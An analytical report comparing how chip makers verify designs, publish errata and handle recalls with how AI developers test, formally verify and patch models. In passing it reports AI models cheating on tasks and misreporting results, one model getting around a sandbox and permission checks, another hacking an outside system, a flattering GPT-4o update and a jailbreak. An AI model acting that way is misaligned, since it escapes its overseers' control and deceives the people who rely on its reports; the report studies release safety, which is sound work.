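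At the current pace of releases, a benchmark chosen a year ahead might be too easy by the time the model is ready. A developer could instead decide early what kind of evidence it needs, such as a test that its strongest current model fails or a minimum number of expert hours, and choose the particular tests later.

Changing less in each release could save the most testing time. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 already shared one set of capability tests. A developer could also share tests across releases by introducing new weights with established safeguards, then keeping those weights in the next release and changing the safeguards or tools. The second release would need fewer new capability tests, though better tools can make a model more dangerous even if its weights stay the same.

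If a new model needed more testing than planned, the developer could also release an improved version of an existing product on schedule, as Intel did with Kaby Lake. Customers would get something new while the riskier model stayed in testing. This would work only if the update was small, and Fable 5.2 showed that a minor version number does not guarantee that.

### Where the comparison breaks down

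A chip tester usually knows the right answer. Intel ran each test on the design and on a reference model, a separate program that calculates what the processor should do. Computers could then compare huge numbers of results without anyone reading them. An AI evaluator can check answers to mathematics problems in the same way. For a question such as whether a model gave too much help with a biology protocol, someone has to judge the answer or train another model to judge it.

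Chip specifications are imperfect too. Miscommunication between engineers caused 11.4% of the bugs in Intel's study, and poor documentation another 4.4%. Harry Foster, who leads the Siemens survey, told Semiconductor Engineering that AI accelerators behave in ways "we don't even know how to describe semantically", which makes them very difficult to test. But a processor's specification defines most of its behaviour, and no AI developer has a specification anywhere near as complete for a general-purpose model.

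Chip makers, like AI evaluators, cannot test every input. Kaivola and colleagues point out that a single instruction working on two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, far too many for any computer to try. But testers can use the design to list internal conditions that matter, and random tests aimed at those conditions tend to reach others that nobody listed. An AI model's weights do not come with such a list. Evaluators can instead list external conditions, such as types of task, tools, languages and attacks, but a coverage score of 90% would not measure dangers they had not imagined.

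Testing every combination takes a long time, even with a crude list of conditions. With 20 types of task, ten tools, ten languages and 20 methods of attack, there are 40,000 combinations. If each test takes eight hours and 500 run at once, trying every combination once takes 640 hours. That is almost 27 days, nearly all of the standards' recommended minimum of 28 calendar days, and one run per combination would miss most rare failures. Chip testers often deal with this by testing blocks separately and then testing a smaller set of interactions. An AI model cannot be divided in that way, because its abilities are spread across weights that training adjusts together.

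Chip makers also have stronger financial reasons to test than AI developers do. A serious fault in the first samples can delay a chip by months, because engineers have to trace it inside a chip they can barely see into, correct the design, wait for the factory to make new samples and test again. An AI developer can change a safeguard or withdraw a model within hours, so releasing early and repairing later looks much cheaper.

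A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a bad release costs a company *L* days of sales, and that *d* extra days of testing delay the launch by the same number of days and reduce the chance of a bad release by Δ*p*. If every day of sales is worth the same, the extra testing pays for itself when:

Δ*p* × *L* > *d*

For a chip maker that would lose 90 days to a respin, one more day of testing is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of a respin by just over one percentage point. For an AI developer that could fix a fault in two days, the extra day would have to lower the risk of a faulty release by 50 points. If the developer instead expected an interruption of 19 days, as happened when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, the extra day would have to lower the risk by about five points. That suspension followed a government order, so a developer deciding alone might expect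 a much shorter interruption.

The calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. Withdrawing a model does not undo a cyberattack or erase instructions someone has already copied. If that harm equals *H* days of the company's sales, testing is worthwhile when Δ*p* × (*L* + *H*) > *d*. With *L* at two days and *H* at 500, an extra day of testing is justified if it lowers the risk by only 0.2 percentage points. The developer would still require a reduction of 50 percentage points if it expected other people to bear all of *H*.

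## What could chip makers prove, and can the same be done for AI?

A division fault in the original Pentium cost Intel $475 million, and the company then spent years learning to prove its arithmetic circuits correct. These proofs cover every possible input, which testing cannot do. But a proof requires an exact description of correct behavior, and nobody can write one for most of what makes an AI model dangerous. Developers have a better chance of proving things about the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that controls what it may access.

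### The Pentium division fault

The Pentium divided numbers by a method similar to long division. At each step, it looked up the next digit of the answer in a table built into the chip. Five cells that should have contained 2 contained 0, so a division that used one of them gave an answer slightly too small. For example, dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 should give about 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374.

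Intel's testers found the fault in mid-1994, more than a year after the chip went on sale, but the company did not announce it. Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia, discovered it independently while calculating with prime numbers. He reported it to Intel that October, then emailed colleagues, and the news spread over the internet.

At first, Intel replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed very accurate calculations. It argued that the fault affected about one in 9 billion random divisions, so a typical spreadsheet user would encounter it once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers containing the chip, assumed heavier use and numbers more likely to trigger the fault. It estimated one error every 24 days and stopped shipping the computers. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 400,000, even though both companies knew what was wrong with the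 chip. AI evaluators face the same uncertainty when they use a failure rate from tests to predict failures in real use, and they usually don't know the cause of the failure.

Intel gave in on 20 December and offered a replacement to any owner who asked. It announced the $475 million charge in January 1995. *Chips with Confidence* (O'Leary, 2016) cites a 2003 analysis which estimated that a similar fault would by then cost $12 billion, because Intel was selling so many more chips.

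Intel had been funding academic research on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a design meets a written specification for every possible input. In early 1995, Intel set up its own research group. The group verified parts of the Pentium Pro's arithmetic unit in 1995 and 1996 and the complete unit in 1997 and 1998. Intel began using the method routinely in product development in 1999, about four years after it set up the group.

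### How can a proof cover every input?

Intel's main technique was symbolic simulation. An ordinary simulation feeds a circuit particular values, such as 0 and 1, while a symbolic simulation feeds it letters that can stand for either value. Each part of the circuit then produces a formula instead of a number.

Take a circuit that adds two one-bit numbers, *p* and *q*. One of its outputs, the sum bit *s*, should be 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. The specification is therefore:

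*s* = (*p* AND NOT *q*) OR (*q* AND NOT *p*)

Suppose a designer builds the circuit differently, and the symbolic simulation produces this formula:

*s* = (*p* OR *q*) AND NOT (*p* AND *q*)

A computer converts both formulas to a standard form in which equivalent formulas look identical. These two match, so a single simulation shows that the circuit is correct for all four combinations of inputs. If the designer had left out the second half, the circuit would compute *p* OR *q*. The computer would then report the case where the formulas differ, *p* = *q* = 1.

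The same approach works for an instruction with two 80-bit inputs. The simulation needs only 160 letters to cover all 2¹⁶⁰ pairs of numbers. At one pair per clock cycle, a finished Core i7 would need about 1.7 × 10³¹ years to try them all.

Some formulas grow too large for a computer to handle, especially in multiplication. Engineers then follow the way the circuit itself divides up the work. To multiply *A* by *B*, the circuit splits *B* into pieces *B*ₙ, each representing a group of *k* bits. It multiplies *A* by each piece and adds the results in their proper positions. Symbolic simulation can check each of these steps separately. A theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical reasoning, then confirms that the steps combine to give the right answer:

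Σ (*A* × *B*ₙ) × 2^(*kn*) = *A* × Σ *B*ₙ × 2^(*kn*) = *A* × *B*

Engineers can also mark a signal as unknown. If a property holds while the signal is unknown, it also holds for every value the signal could take (Bar Kama and Kaivola, 2021, *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation*). This lets engineers verify one operation without modelling everything else the chip is doing at the time.

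### What Intel proved

The Pentium 4 was the first Intel project to use formal verification on a large scale during design. By tape-out, the team had more than 10,000 proofs and had found over 100 bugs with them. Those were a small share of the bugs Intel recorded, but the team believed its other pre-silicon tests would have missed about 20 of those found by proof. Schubert's *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors* gives slightly different figures of about 14,000 specifications and 18 critical bugs.

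Two of these bugs were in basic arithmetic. In one, the chip sometimes carried a 1 during addition when there was nothing to carry. In the other, the one-in-5 × 10²⁰ bug, it mishandled the rounding of certain products. A chip doing a billion random multiplications per second would take nearly 16,000 years on average to reach that second bug. The team thought either bug could have led to another recall like the Pentium's.

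Proofs also found faults in how parts of the chip worked together. One was a deadlock, in which units wait for each other forever, and it took 21 clock cycles to develop. Several designers had written the code involved, and Schubert considers it nearly impossible for people working on separate areas to think through every sequence of that length. By 2003, Intel had found no design errors in the areas it had formally verified.

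For the Core i7, Intel used proofs in place of most testing of the execution cluster, the large block that carries out the processor's calculations. The block handled more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small operations into which a processor breaks down a program's instructions. Five to eight people worked on the proofs at any one time, about 20 person-years in total. Kaivola and colleagues describe the team as comparable in size to a normal testing team for such a block, "perhaps slightly on the high side".

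The team also had to keep the proofs up to date while the design was still changing. Computers reran a representative selection on the latest versions every night, which caught most of the new faults, and reran all the completed proofs every week. This took a fraction of the computing power that simulation tests normally need. The team turned its assumptions about the rest of the chip into automatic checks and ran them during whole-chip simulations. Many of the assumptions needed correction.

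### What the proofs missed

Three bugs in the execution cluster reached the first samples, fewer than in any other block. Intel had to fix them before the chip was good enough for production.

| What the chip did wrong | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|
| It signalled an event incorrectly when it passed negative infinity directly from one operation to another | The specification was incomplete and allowed either behaviour |
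| When two threads (streams of instructions) broadcast a setting at the same moment, it could store one thread's value for both | The team had not yet verified that part of the circuit |
| It reported the wrong type of error for certain memory operations | The circuit correctly followed its protocol with the memory block, but the protocol itself was wrong |

Whole-chip simulation caught two more bugs that the proofs had missed. One was the mistake inherited from an earlier project, and the other was in logic that the team had not finished verifying. Kaivola and colleagues attribute three of the five misses to incorrect specifications, counting the flawed protocol as one, two to late work, and none to an error in a completed proof.

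Proofs do not remove the pressure of a launch date. Intel completed much of the Core i7's remaining verification after tape-out, when the chip was still months from going on sale. An AI developer that had to release before finishing a proof would know nothing for certain about the part left unproven. It would also need ordinary tests to catch mistakes in the specification, as Intel did.

### Spectre and Meltdown

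In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that could steal data from processors even when every instruction gave the correct result. Both exploit a common time-saving technique in which a processor works ahead before it is clear whether the results will be needed, then discards any it should not have calculated.

Suppose an attacker gets the processor to read a secret number, 65, during this early work and use it to choose item 65 from a list in memory. The processor then discards the calculation, but item 65 remains in the cache, a small store of recently used data. The attacker measures how long each item on the list takes to read. Item 65 arrives fastest, which reveals the secret.

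Bar Kama and Kaivola point out that this is not a fault in the traditional sense, because the processor never returns the secret to the attacker as the result of an instruction. A proof that every instruction returns the right answer would still be valid. The harm came about because the specifications did not require that discarded work leave no trace an attacker can read.

Adding "do not leak secrets" to the specification was not straightforward, because the execution cluster cannot tell which data are secret. Intel's engineers instead required the result of every operation to depend only on that operation's own inputs. For each operation *u*, there must be some function *f* such that:

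result of *u* = *f*(inputs of *u*)

Operations with fully specified results already met this rule if their proofs were complete. But designers had left some results undefined when they did not expect anyone to use them, and in those cases a circuit could pass on data left behind by an earlier operation. The engineers found several previously unknown leaks of this kind without needing a complete specification of each operation, which makes the approach promising for AI systems that nobody can specify fully.

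### Can anyone prove that a model is safe?

Researchers can already prove some things about neural networks. The most common example is that small changes to an image will not change how a network classifies it. For an image *x*, the claim is:

if every pixel of *x*′ is within ε of the same pixel in *x*, then class(*x*′) = class(*x*)

The proof covers an enormous number of altered images, but they are all close to one original, so the researchers need another proof for the next image.

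Networks that control physical systems can have more useful specifications. In 2017, researchers verified properties of an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system made up of 45 networks, each with 300 internal units. They proved, for example, that a network would advise a strong right turn when another aircraft was close and approaching from the left, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed. Each network took only five numbers as input, so engineers could describe the dangerous situations exactly.

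Larger networks are difficult because many of their units behave in two ways, passing on a positive number but replacing a negative one with zero. Take a network with two such units and two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1:

*y* = max(0, *a* − *b*) + max(0, *b* − *a*)

A quick method limits each term to at most 1, which gives an upper limit of 2 for *y*. The true limit is 1, because at least one term is always zero. To prove this, the verifier can consider *a* ≥ *b* and *a* < *b* separately. In a larger network, each unit whose output could be either zero or positive may double the number of cases, so 50 such units could produce about 10¹⁵. Modern tools use better estimates to avoid checking most of these cases. By 2025, α,β-CROWN, one of the leading tools, could verify properties of some image networks with millions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

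Large language models are much bigger. Some with openly published weights had about a trillion parameters in 2025, 100,000 times as many as a network with 10 million. Proofs about transformers, the kind of network behind these models, have mostly involved tiny examples. In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved minimum accuracy levels for one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. They found that short proofs seemed to require understanding how the network worked. Intel's engineers had that understanding from the start because people had designed the multiplier from parts with known functions. Nobody designs a language model's weights this way, and nobody appears to have proved a useful safety property of a frontier model that holds for every possible prompt.

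Even a verifier that could handle a frontier model would need a precise definition of the property to check. To verify that a model "does not help anyone build a weapon," someone would have to write a formula that determines whether a given answer helps. The same laboratory advice could be routine for a vaccine researcher, useless to a novice and decisive for someone stuck on one step of building a weapon. An attacker could also split a plan across many conversations that each look harmless.

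A developer could try to avoid the problem by using a classifier as the specification and proving that the model never gives an answer the classifier rates as dangerous. That claim is precise, but it would allow any dangerous answer the classifier failed to recognise, much as the Core i7's specification allowed the wrong behaviour for negative infinity. Chip makers have a milder version of this difficulty. O'Leary notes that engineers can write clear, exact specifications for arithmetic, but describe much of a chip's other behaviour in English, tables and diagrams.

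Some supporters of formal methods have therefore turned to easier targets. The newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* used to be called *Progress in GSAI*, short for "guaranteed safe AI". Its writer still likes the paper that inspired the old name but calls it "very scifi". The writer now sees more value in applying formal methods directly to AI security.

### Proving the software around the model

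Until recently, software proofs required too much labor for most projects. The proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years, similar to the Core i7 effort. AI models were not much help at first. *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes a benchmark called Verina, on which the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, completed only 3.6% of the proofs with one attempt at each task.

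By October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem were using Claude to prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this as evidence that such proofs no longer require years of expert work. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

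The researchers started with the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned each test into a claim that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program would exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude then wrote the proofs. Reusing the tests largely solved the problem of finding a specification, since programmers had already chosen what to test and everyone agrees that a program should not crash.

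*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), published on the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a memory overflow in libexpat, a library for reading structured text files. Claude separately proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format met the published standard.

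A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. That is far more than anyone could reasonably review, so a small, separate program called a proof checker verifies each step instead. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proofs an especially good task for language models, because the checker rejects any false step a model invents and the model has to try again. A model therefore has very little chance of getting an invalid proof past the checker. Few other kinds of AI-written safety evidence have this protection. A risk assessment written by a model, for example, can mislead its readers.

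People still need to review what the proof covers. Anthropic and Theorem modelled each program running alone in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a RISC-V processor. Most commercial servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux, which the security company Zellic believes is the first published proof of its kind. Real services also handle many requests at once, and one of the Core i7's escaped bugs appeared only when two threads acted at the same time.

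A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing. A permission system that gave every user an administrator's rights could still meet a no-crash specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such mistakes as logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. They rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. Someone has to state those rules explicitly before a proof can rule out logic bugs.

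That can be harder than it looks. kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers* examines a compression library with this theorem for any input smaller than a gigabyte:

decompress(compress(*data*)) = *data*

The theorem does not fully define correct compression, because a pair of functions that returned the data unchanged would also satisfy it. The library also has proofs of other theorems, so this shows the limits of reading one theorem alone, not a fault in the library. According to samsclass.info, a Claude agent did more than 105 million fuzzing runs on the library over a weekend and found two bugs, both outside the verified code.

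Users can easily lose track of where the verified code ends. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (February 2026) reported five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that promotes formal verification. Cryspen accused Symbolic Software of acting in bad faith and published its own account of what verification can and cannot do. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but places little confidence in the label "verified". That caution seems justified, because a system card that called a sandbox "formally verified" would mean little unless the developer also published the specification and listed the parts outside the proof.

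### Which parts of a release gate could developers prove?

A release gate combines judgements about a model with software that enforces them. Developers could prove that the software enforces these judgements correctly, but they cannot prove that the judgements are wise.

| Rule | What developers could prove | What people would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only an approved model goes live | The system loads weights only if their digital fingerprint is on the approved list | Whether the tests behind the approval were good enough |
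| A classifier screens every answer | No path through the software lets an answer reach a user without screening | How many harmful answers the classifier misses |
| The model cannot exceed its permissions | The software runs a command only if the written policy allows it | Whether the policy allows too much |
| Every action leaves a record | The software writes a log entry before it runs a command | Whether anyone would notice a problem in the log |

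The first rule would help when the developer releases a different checkpoint from the one evaluators tested, as has happened to several of them. A fingerprint check would show for certain whether the two were the same, though it would not make results from an early checkpoint apply to the final one.

Access controls are probably the best place to start. The property would be:

for every possible model output *m*, if the software runs command *c* in response to *m*, the policy allows *c*

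The proof would treat the model's output as an unknown, like the letters in a symbolic simulation, so it would cover outputs from the next model as well as the current one. Tests cannot provide this assurance, because a sandbox that contained one model may have a flaw that only a more capable model can find. Proofs might have exposed the sandbox flaw and the broken permission checks that Claude Mythos 5.1 got around, if the specifications had covered them.

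Borrowing from Intel's rule about data leaks, a developer could also require a permission decision to depend only on the command, the user's identity and the policy. The decision would then stay the same whatever explanation the model wrote for needing more access. The developer could prove this without defining persuasion or deception.

A proof of this kind covers only the routes in its model of the computer. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks used timing, which the usual description of a processor did not include. A very capable AI model might also look for routes the engineers left out, so testers would still need to attack the real system.

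The first proof of a component might take longer than the two months or so between releases, but developers could prepare it using software already in service. Later proofs should take less work if the software changes less than the model does. For the Pentium 4's memory unit, one proof took 12 person-quarters, each equal to three months of one person's work. Adapting it to the next two versions of the chip took 5 and then 1.5. Intel had also switched to a more powerful tool after the first version, so reuse explains only part of the reduction.

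O'Leary writes that for a product line with many versions, "the cost of verifying is less important than the cost of re-verifying." Theorem's *lf-lean* argues that developers can also derive much of a new specification from the old one, because many new software features only rearrange existing ones. An AI developer could rerun its proofs automatically after each change to the surrounding software, as Intel reran its own every night. If a repair to the screening software accidentally opened a way around the classifier, the proof would fail before launch. The developer would still have to test whether a change to the classifier itself had made it less accurate.

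Proofs could also make better use of external evaluators' time. An evaluator with the code, the specification and the proof could run the checker itself instead of taking the developer's word for the result. It could then spend its few days on the specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that this is now the bottleneck, because AI can write so much of the proof. Its example comes from the software around AI models. The head of Anthropic's coding tool asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the company's toolkit for building agents, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs but say it does not yet establish that the code is correct. For that, Anthropic would also have to write down everything the toolkit should and should not let an agent do. It could ask evaluators to review that list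 before the next model was ready to test.

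## What happens to faults that get through?

Almost every processor goes on sale with design errors. Sarangi wrote in 2007 that manufacturers discover and publish tens or even hundreds of them per processor after shipment. Chip makers therefore have an established routine for rating faults, telling customers about them and deciding whether to fix them. A developer that runs an AI model on its own computers can respond faster, sometimes within hours. But it cannot recall weights it has published or undo an attack, and any repair needs testing too because it may change other behaviour.

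### How chip makers handle a fault

A report of a fault can come from a customer, an outside researcher or the company's own continuing tests. Engineers try to reproduce the fault by finding the conditions that cause it, then rate how much harm it could do. The company publishes an erratum, an entry in its list of known design faults.

The company can tell customers how to avoid the conditions that cause the fault. It can send out a microcode update, which changes the chip's internal instructions, or disable the faulty feature. For example, some systems with several processors temporarily ran without prefetching, which loads data before the processor needs it, because of a fault in the Pentium 4. For a serious fault, the company can manufacture a revised chip or recall the ones it has sold, as Intel did with the Itanium 2. It can also leave the fault unfixed.

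In March 2025, AMD (2025) listed 37 errata for one version of its EPYC 9005 server processors. Erratum 1560 involves an accessory that connects through CXL, a standard for linking processors to other hardware. In plain words, the entry reads:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Description | The accessory or the whole system may hang if a certain type of CXL device is installed and a power-saving state is enabled |
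| Potential effect | The system may hang or reset |
| Suggested workaround | Disable the power-saving state if such a device is present |
| Fix planned | None |

Customers without such a device can ignore the entry, while the others probably use a little more electricity. The fault remains in the chip, but everyone can avoid triggering it. Most of the 37 entries have no planned fix.

The list keeps growing after launch, so a chip can evidently be good enough to sell long before its maker knows all its faults. For a sister version of the same processor, AMD (2025) published its first list in January 2025 and had added 19 entries by July, for a total of 45.

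A more serious fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors became public in October 2025. It affected RDSEED, an instruction that supplies random numbers for tasks such as making encryption keys. Two forms of the instruction returned zero too often while signalling that they had worked. The report appeared on a public mailing list for Linux developers, so AMD did not get the usual private warning to prepare a fix first.

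AMD published a notice on 23 October and rated the fault 7.2 out of 10 (high) on the standard scale for security flaws. Five days later, it added three workarounds, such as using the unaffected form of the instruction, and released the first microcode fixes. Updates for other products followed between 10 November and 26 December. Linux developers wrote a patch, *x86/CPU/AMD*, that checks the microcode version when a computer starts and disables the instruction if the version is too old. Customers could therefore protect themselves weeks before some of the permanent fixes arrived.

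### Why testing one condition at a time misses faults

*RemembERR*, a research database, covers every publicly available erratum for Intel Core and AMD processors from 2008 to 2022. It began with 2,563 entries, but many described the same fault in different products. Removing the duplicates left 1,128, with 743 from Intel and 385 from AMD. Two researchers independently classified each fault by its triggers, the setting in which it appeared and its effects, and resolved their disagreements over seven rounds.

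Of the errata studied, 49% needed two or more kinds of trigger. Erratum 1560 also needs two, so a test with only the CXL device or only the power-saving state would miss it. Changes in power state were among the most common triggers, and more than two-thirds of the faults involved virtual machines or a special mode for managing the system.

The other half of the errata needed only one kind of trigger but still escaped testing. A single trigger may cause a fault only at a certain moment or in a certain setting, so testing each condition once would probably not have caught them all. The 49% is also a share of only the faults that got past the chip makers' tests. Those tests may already have removed many of the simpler faults, so the share among all design faults could be lower.

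The number of possible combinations grows quickly. A tester with 30 conditions can check each one in 30 tests, but there are 30 × 29 ÷ 2 = 435 pairs. A test that turns on ten conditions covers 45 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. When a test fails, engineers still have to work out which conditions caused the failure. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *ISAAC* that the rarest combinations may appear only after enormous numbers of random tests, while the pressure to launch limits testing to a few weeks or months.

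AI evaluators could plan their tests in the same way, giving a model a long task in an unusual language with a new tool rather than testing each condition separately. They might still miss a dangerous combination, but they would make better use of a short access window.

Intel suggested no workaround for 35.9% of its errata, and AMD suggested none for 28.1% of its own. Some faults persisted through 11 generations of processors.

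### Intel's unstable processors

The fault in Intel's 13th- and 14th-generation desktop processors damaged the chips, so workarounds and microcode were not enough. Users first reported problems in December 2022, a few months after the 13th generation went on sale, according to the timeline in Mujtaba's *Intel Extends Warranty of Boxed 14th & 13th Gen CPUs*. Games crashed, sometimes with a message about video memory that suggested a faulty graphics card. Intel announced an investigation in April 2024, 16 months after the first reports. NVIDIA said the same month that its graphics chips were not the cause.

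Hannaford's *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update* gives Intel's final explanation, which is that high voltage and temperature aged a circuit that distributes the processor's clock signal. As the circuit aged, the processor needed more voltage to work reliably and crashed when it did not get enough. Intel found four situations that could cause the damage and dealt with them one after another.

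| Date | Response | What it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Recommended power settings | Motherboards that exceeded Intel's power guidance |
| June 2024 | Microcode 0x125 | i9 processors that kept running at high performance when hot |
| August 2024 | Microcode 0x129 | Requests for very high voltage |
| September 2024 | Microcode 0x12B | High voltage while the processor was idle or lightly used |

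Intel said at the time that the August update limited voltage requests above 1.55 volts, but its *Link to Summary Article for Gen 13/14 K-SKU Desktop Processors* called the update only a "partial mitigation". After the September update, Intel received a small number of reports about systems that had run for several days under light load, and it released another version, 0x12F, in response.

None of these updates could repair a damaged chip. The Tom's Hardware article *Intel announces two extra years of warranty amid chip crashing* reported that owners of crashing processors would need replacements, and that nobody yet knew whether other chips had hidden damage. Intel did not recall the processors or stop selling them. It apologised for its slow communication and extended the warranty by two years, to a maximum of five years from purchase.

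More testing of new samples would probably not have revealed this fault, because the damage built up over time. Testers would have had to run the chips for a long time, including at idle. An AI model's mistakes can build up similarly over a long task, although its weights do not wear out.

### What can an AI developer do about a fault?

AI developers have rough equivalents for each of the chip makers' responses, though they work differently.

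| Chip maker's response | AI equivalent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Workaround | A new filter or new standing instructions for the model | The fault remains, and users may find a way around the change |
| Microcode update | Further training | Other behaviour may change |
| Disabling a feature | Removing a tool or restricting who can use the model | Legitimate users lose it too |
| Revised chip | A new model version | It may have new faults |
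| Recall | Suspending the model or rolling back to an earlier version | Neither affects copies outside the developer's control |
| No fix | Describing the fault and leaving it | Users have to protect themselves |

OpenAI used two of these responses in April 2025. On 25 April, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Two days later, it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and on 28 April it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about a day. The update had done well in automated tests and a trial with users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and launched the update anyway.

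OpenAI later concluded that several changes that had each seemed beneficial on their own might have caused the problem together. That resembles an erratum with more than one trigger. OpenAI could return to the old version because it did not have the same problem, or at least had less of it, but a rollback cannot remove a fault that both versions share.

A suspension stops all use of a model while people investigate. A chip maker could not stop millions of processors from working in a single evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026. It barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Customers could still use its other models.

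The government had apparently learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said that the only flaws shown in the demonstration it reviewed were a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The government did not explain its concern in its letter, so outsiders could not compare its assessment with Anthropic's. AMD, by contrast, published a description, severity score and workarounds for the RDSEED fault.

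Company staff and government specialists then examined the models together. A source in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown could go through the models' behaviour under stress line by line with the specialists. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reported that the government lifted its restrictions on 30 June and that Fable 5 returned the next day with the jailbreak addressed.

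Staged release limits the harm before anyone finds a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol went to trusted partners 13 days before its wider release. Suppose a model fails once in a million tasks and the partners run 100,000 tasks a day. They would complete 1.3 million tasks in 13 days, giving a chance of seeing at least one failure of:

1 − e^(−1.3) ≈ 73%

A fault that occurs once in a million tasks would appear about ten times a day after general release, if the model handles ten million tasks daily. A staged release is more useful if partners report failures and the developer is willing to delay the next stage. It is a poor test for jailbreaks, because trusted partners have little reason to attack the model.

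A developer can also restrict what its own staff do with a model. In August 2026, OpenAI halted some internal activities involving a new model because it might pose a cyber threat, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

### Does anyone publish a fault list for a model?

No frontier developer appears to publish a running list of every known fault in each model, with its triggers, the affected versions and the planned fix. System cards describe many problems, but mostly those known at launch. Release notes record changes, and separate reports cover some major incidents. A customer who wants to know whether a particular fault still exists may have to search all of these and still not find the answer.

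peralice's tests of Fable 5.1 and 5.2 contain almost enough information for an erratum. A hypothetical entry could say:

| Field | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Fault | The model cheats on some tasks and may misreport its results |
| Affected versions | Fable 5.1 (57% of runs in one test) and Fable 5.2 (34%) |
| Known trigger | An environment that makes cheating tempting |
| Other conditions | Mentioning a benchmark of agent behaviour greatly reduces the rate in 5.2, but not in 5.1 |
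| Workaround | Recalculate important results with separate software |
| Fix planned | To be completed by Anthropic |

An entry like this would warn users and give the next evaluator a test to repeat.

AMD defines an erratum as a deviation from the product's specification, which gives its engineers a standard for what to list. AI developers would have to choose a standard, and could start with their own descriptions of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These are far less exact than a processor's manual, but they are clear enough about some faults, such as lying to a user about completed work.

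Publishing details of a fault can help attackers, particularly if the fault is a jailbreak. Chip makers have the same problem, and in some of its published errata AMD describes the trigger only as "a highly specific and detailed set of internal timing conditions". An AI developer could likewise publish a jailbreak's severity, the affected versions and the date of the fix, and give the prompt and other details to evaluators privately.

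Incident-reporting laws cover a much narrower set of events. California's Senate Bill 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls outside a test, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state keeps individual reports confidential and publishes only anonymised summaries.

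Under the EU's Code of Practice, the deadline for an initial report to the EU's AI Office depends on the harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (such as the theft of model weights), ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Neither system would require a developer to tell customers that a model sometimes invents test results.

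Public disclosure can take much longer. *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (lamplighter, 2026) excerpts a BBC report that OpenAI's models were involved in incidents in June 2026 that became public only in late September. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so people had been deciding whether to use those models without information about the June incidents.

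### What a patch cannot do

If customers reach a model through its developer's computers, the developer can protect all of them with one change. This is a large advantage over chipmakers. Intel had to send its microcode update through motherboard makers, expected the process to take several weeks, and still depended on owners to install it.

The developer loses this advantage once the weights leave its computers. It can release a corrected version, but people can keep using and sharing the old one. They can also train away the model's refusals or remove the filters around it. Intel could ask customers to exchange Pentiums that had the division fault, but returning one copy of a model's weights doesn't remove the others. The same applies to stolen weights, and a thief has even less reason to cooperate.

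A patch also cannot reverse what a model has already done. In early August 2026, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company misconfigured the model's internet access. Correcting the configuration or changing the model could not undo the intrusion. US lawmakers were then working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. A switch controlled by the developer could stop later attacks by a hosted model, but not by copies running elsewhere. Testing before release therefore matters more than fast repairs when weights are published or attacks are irreversible.

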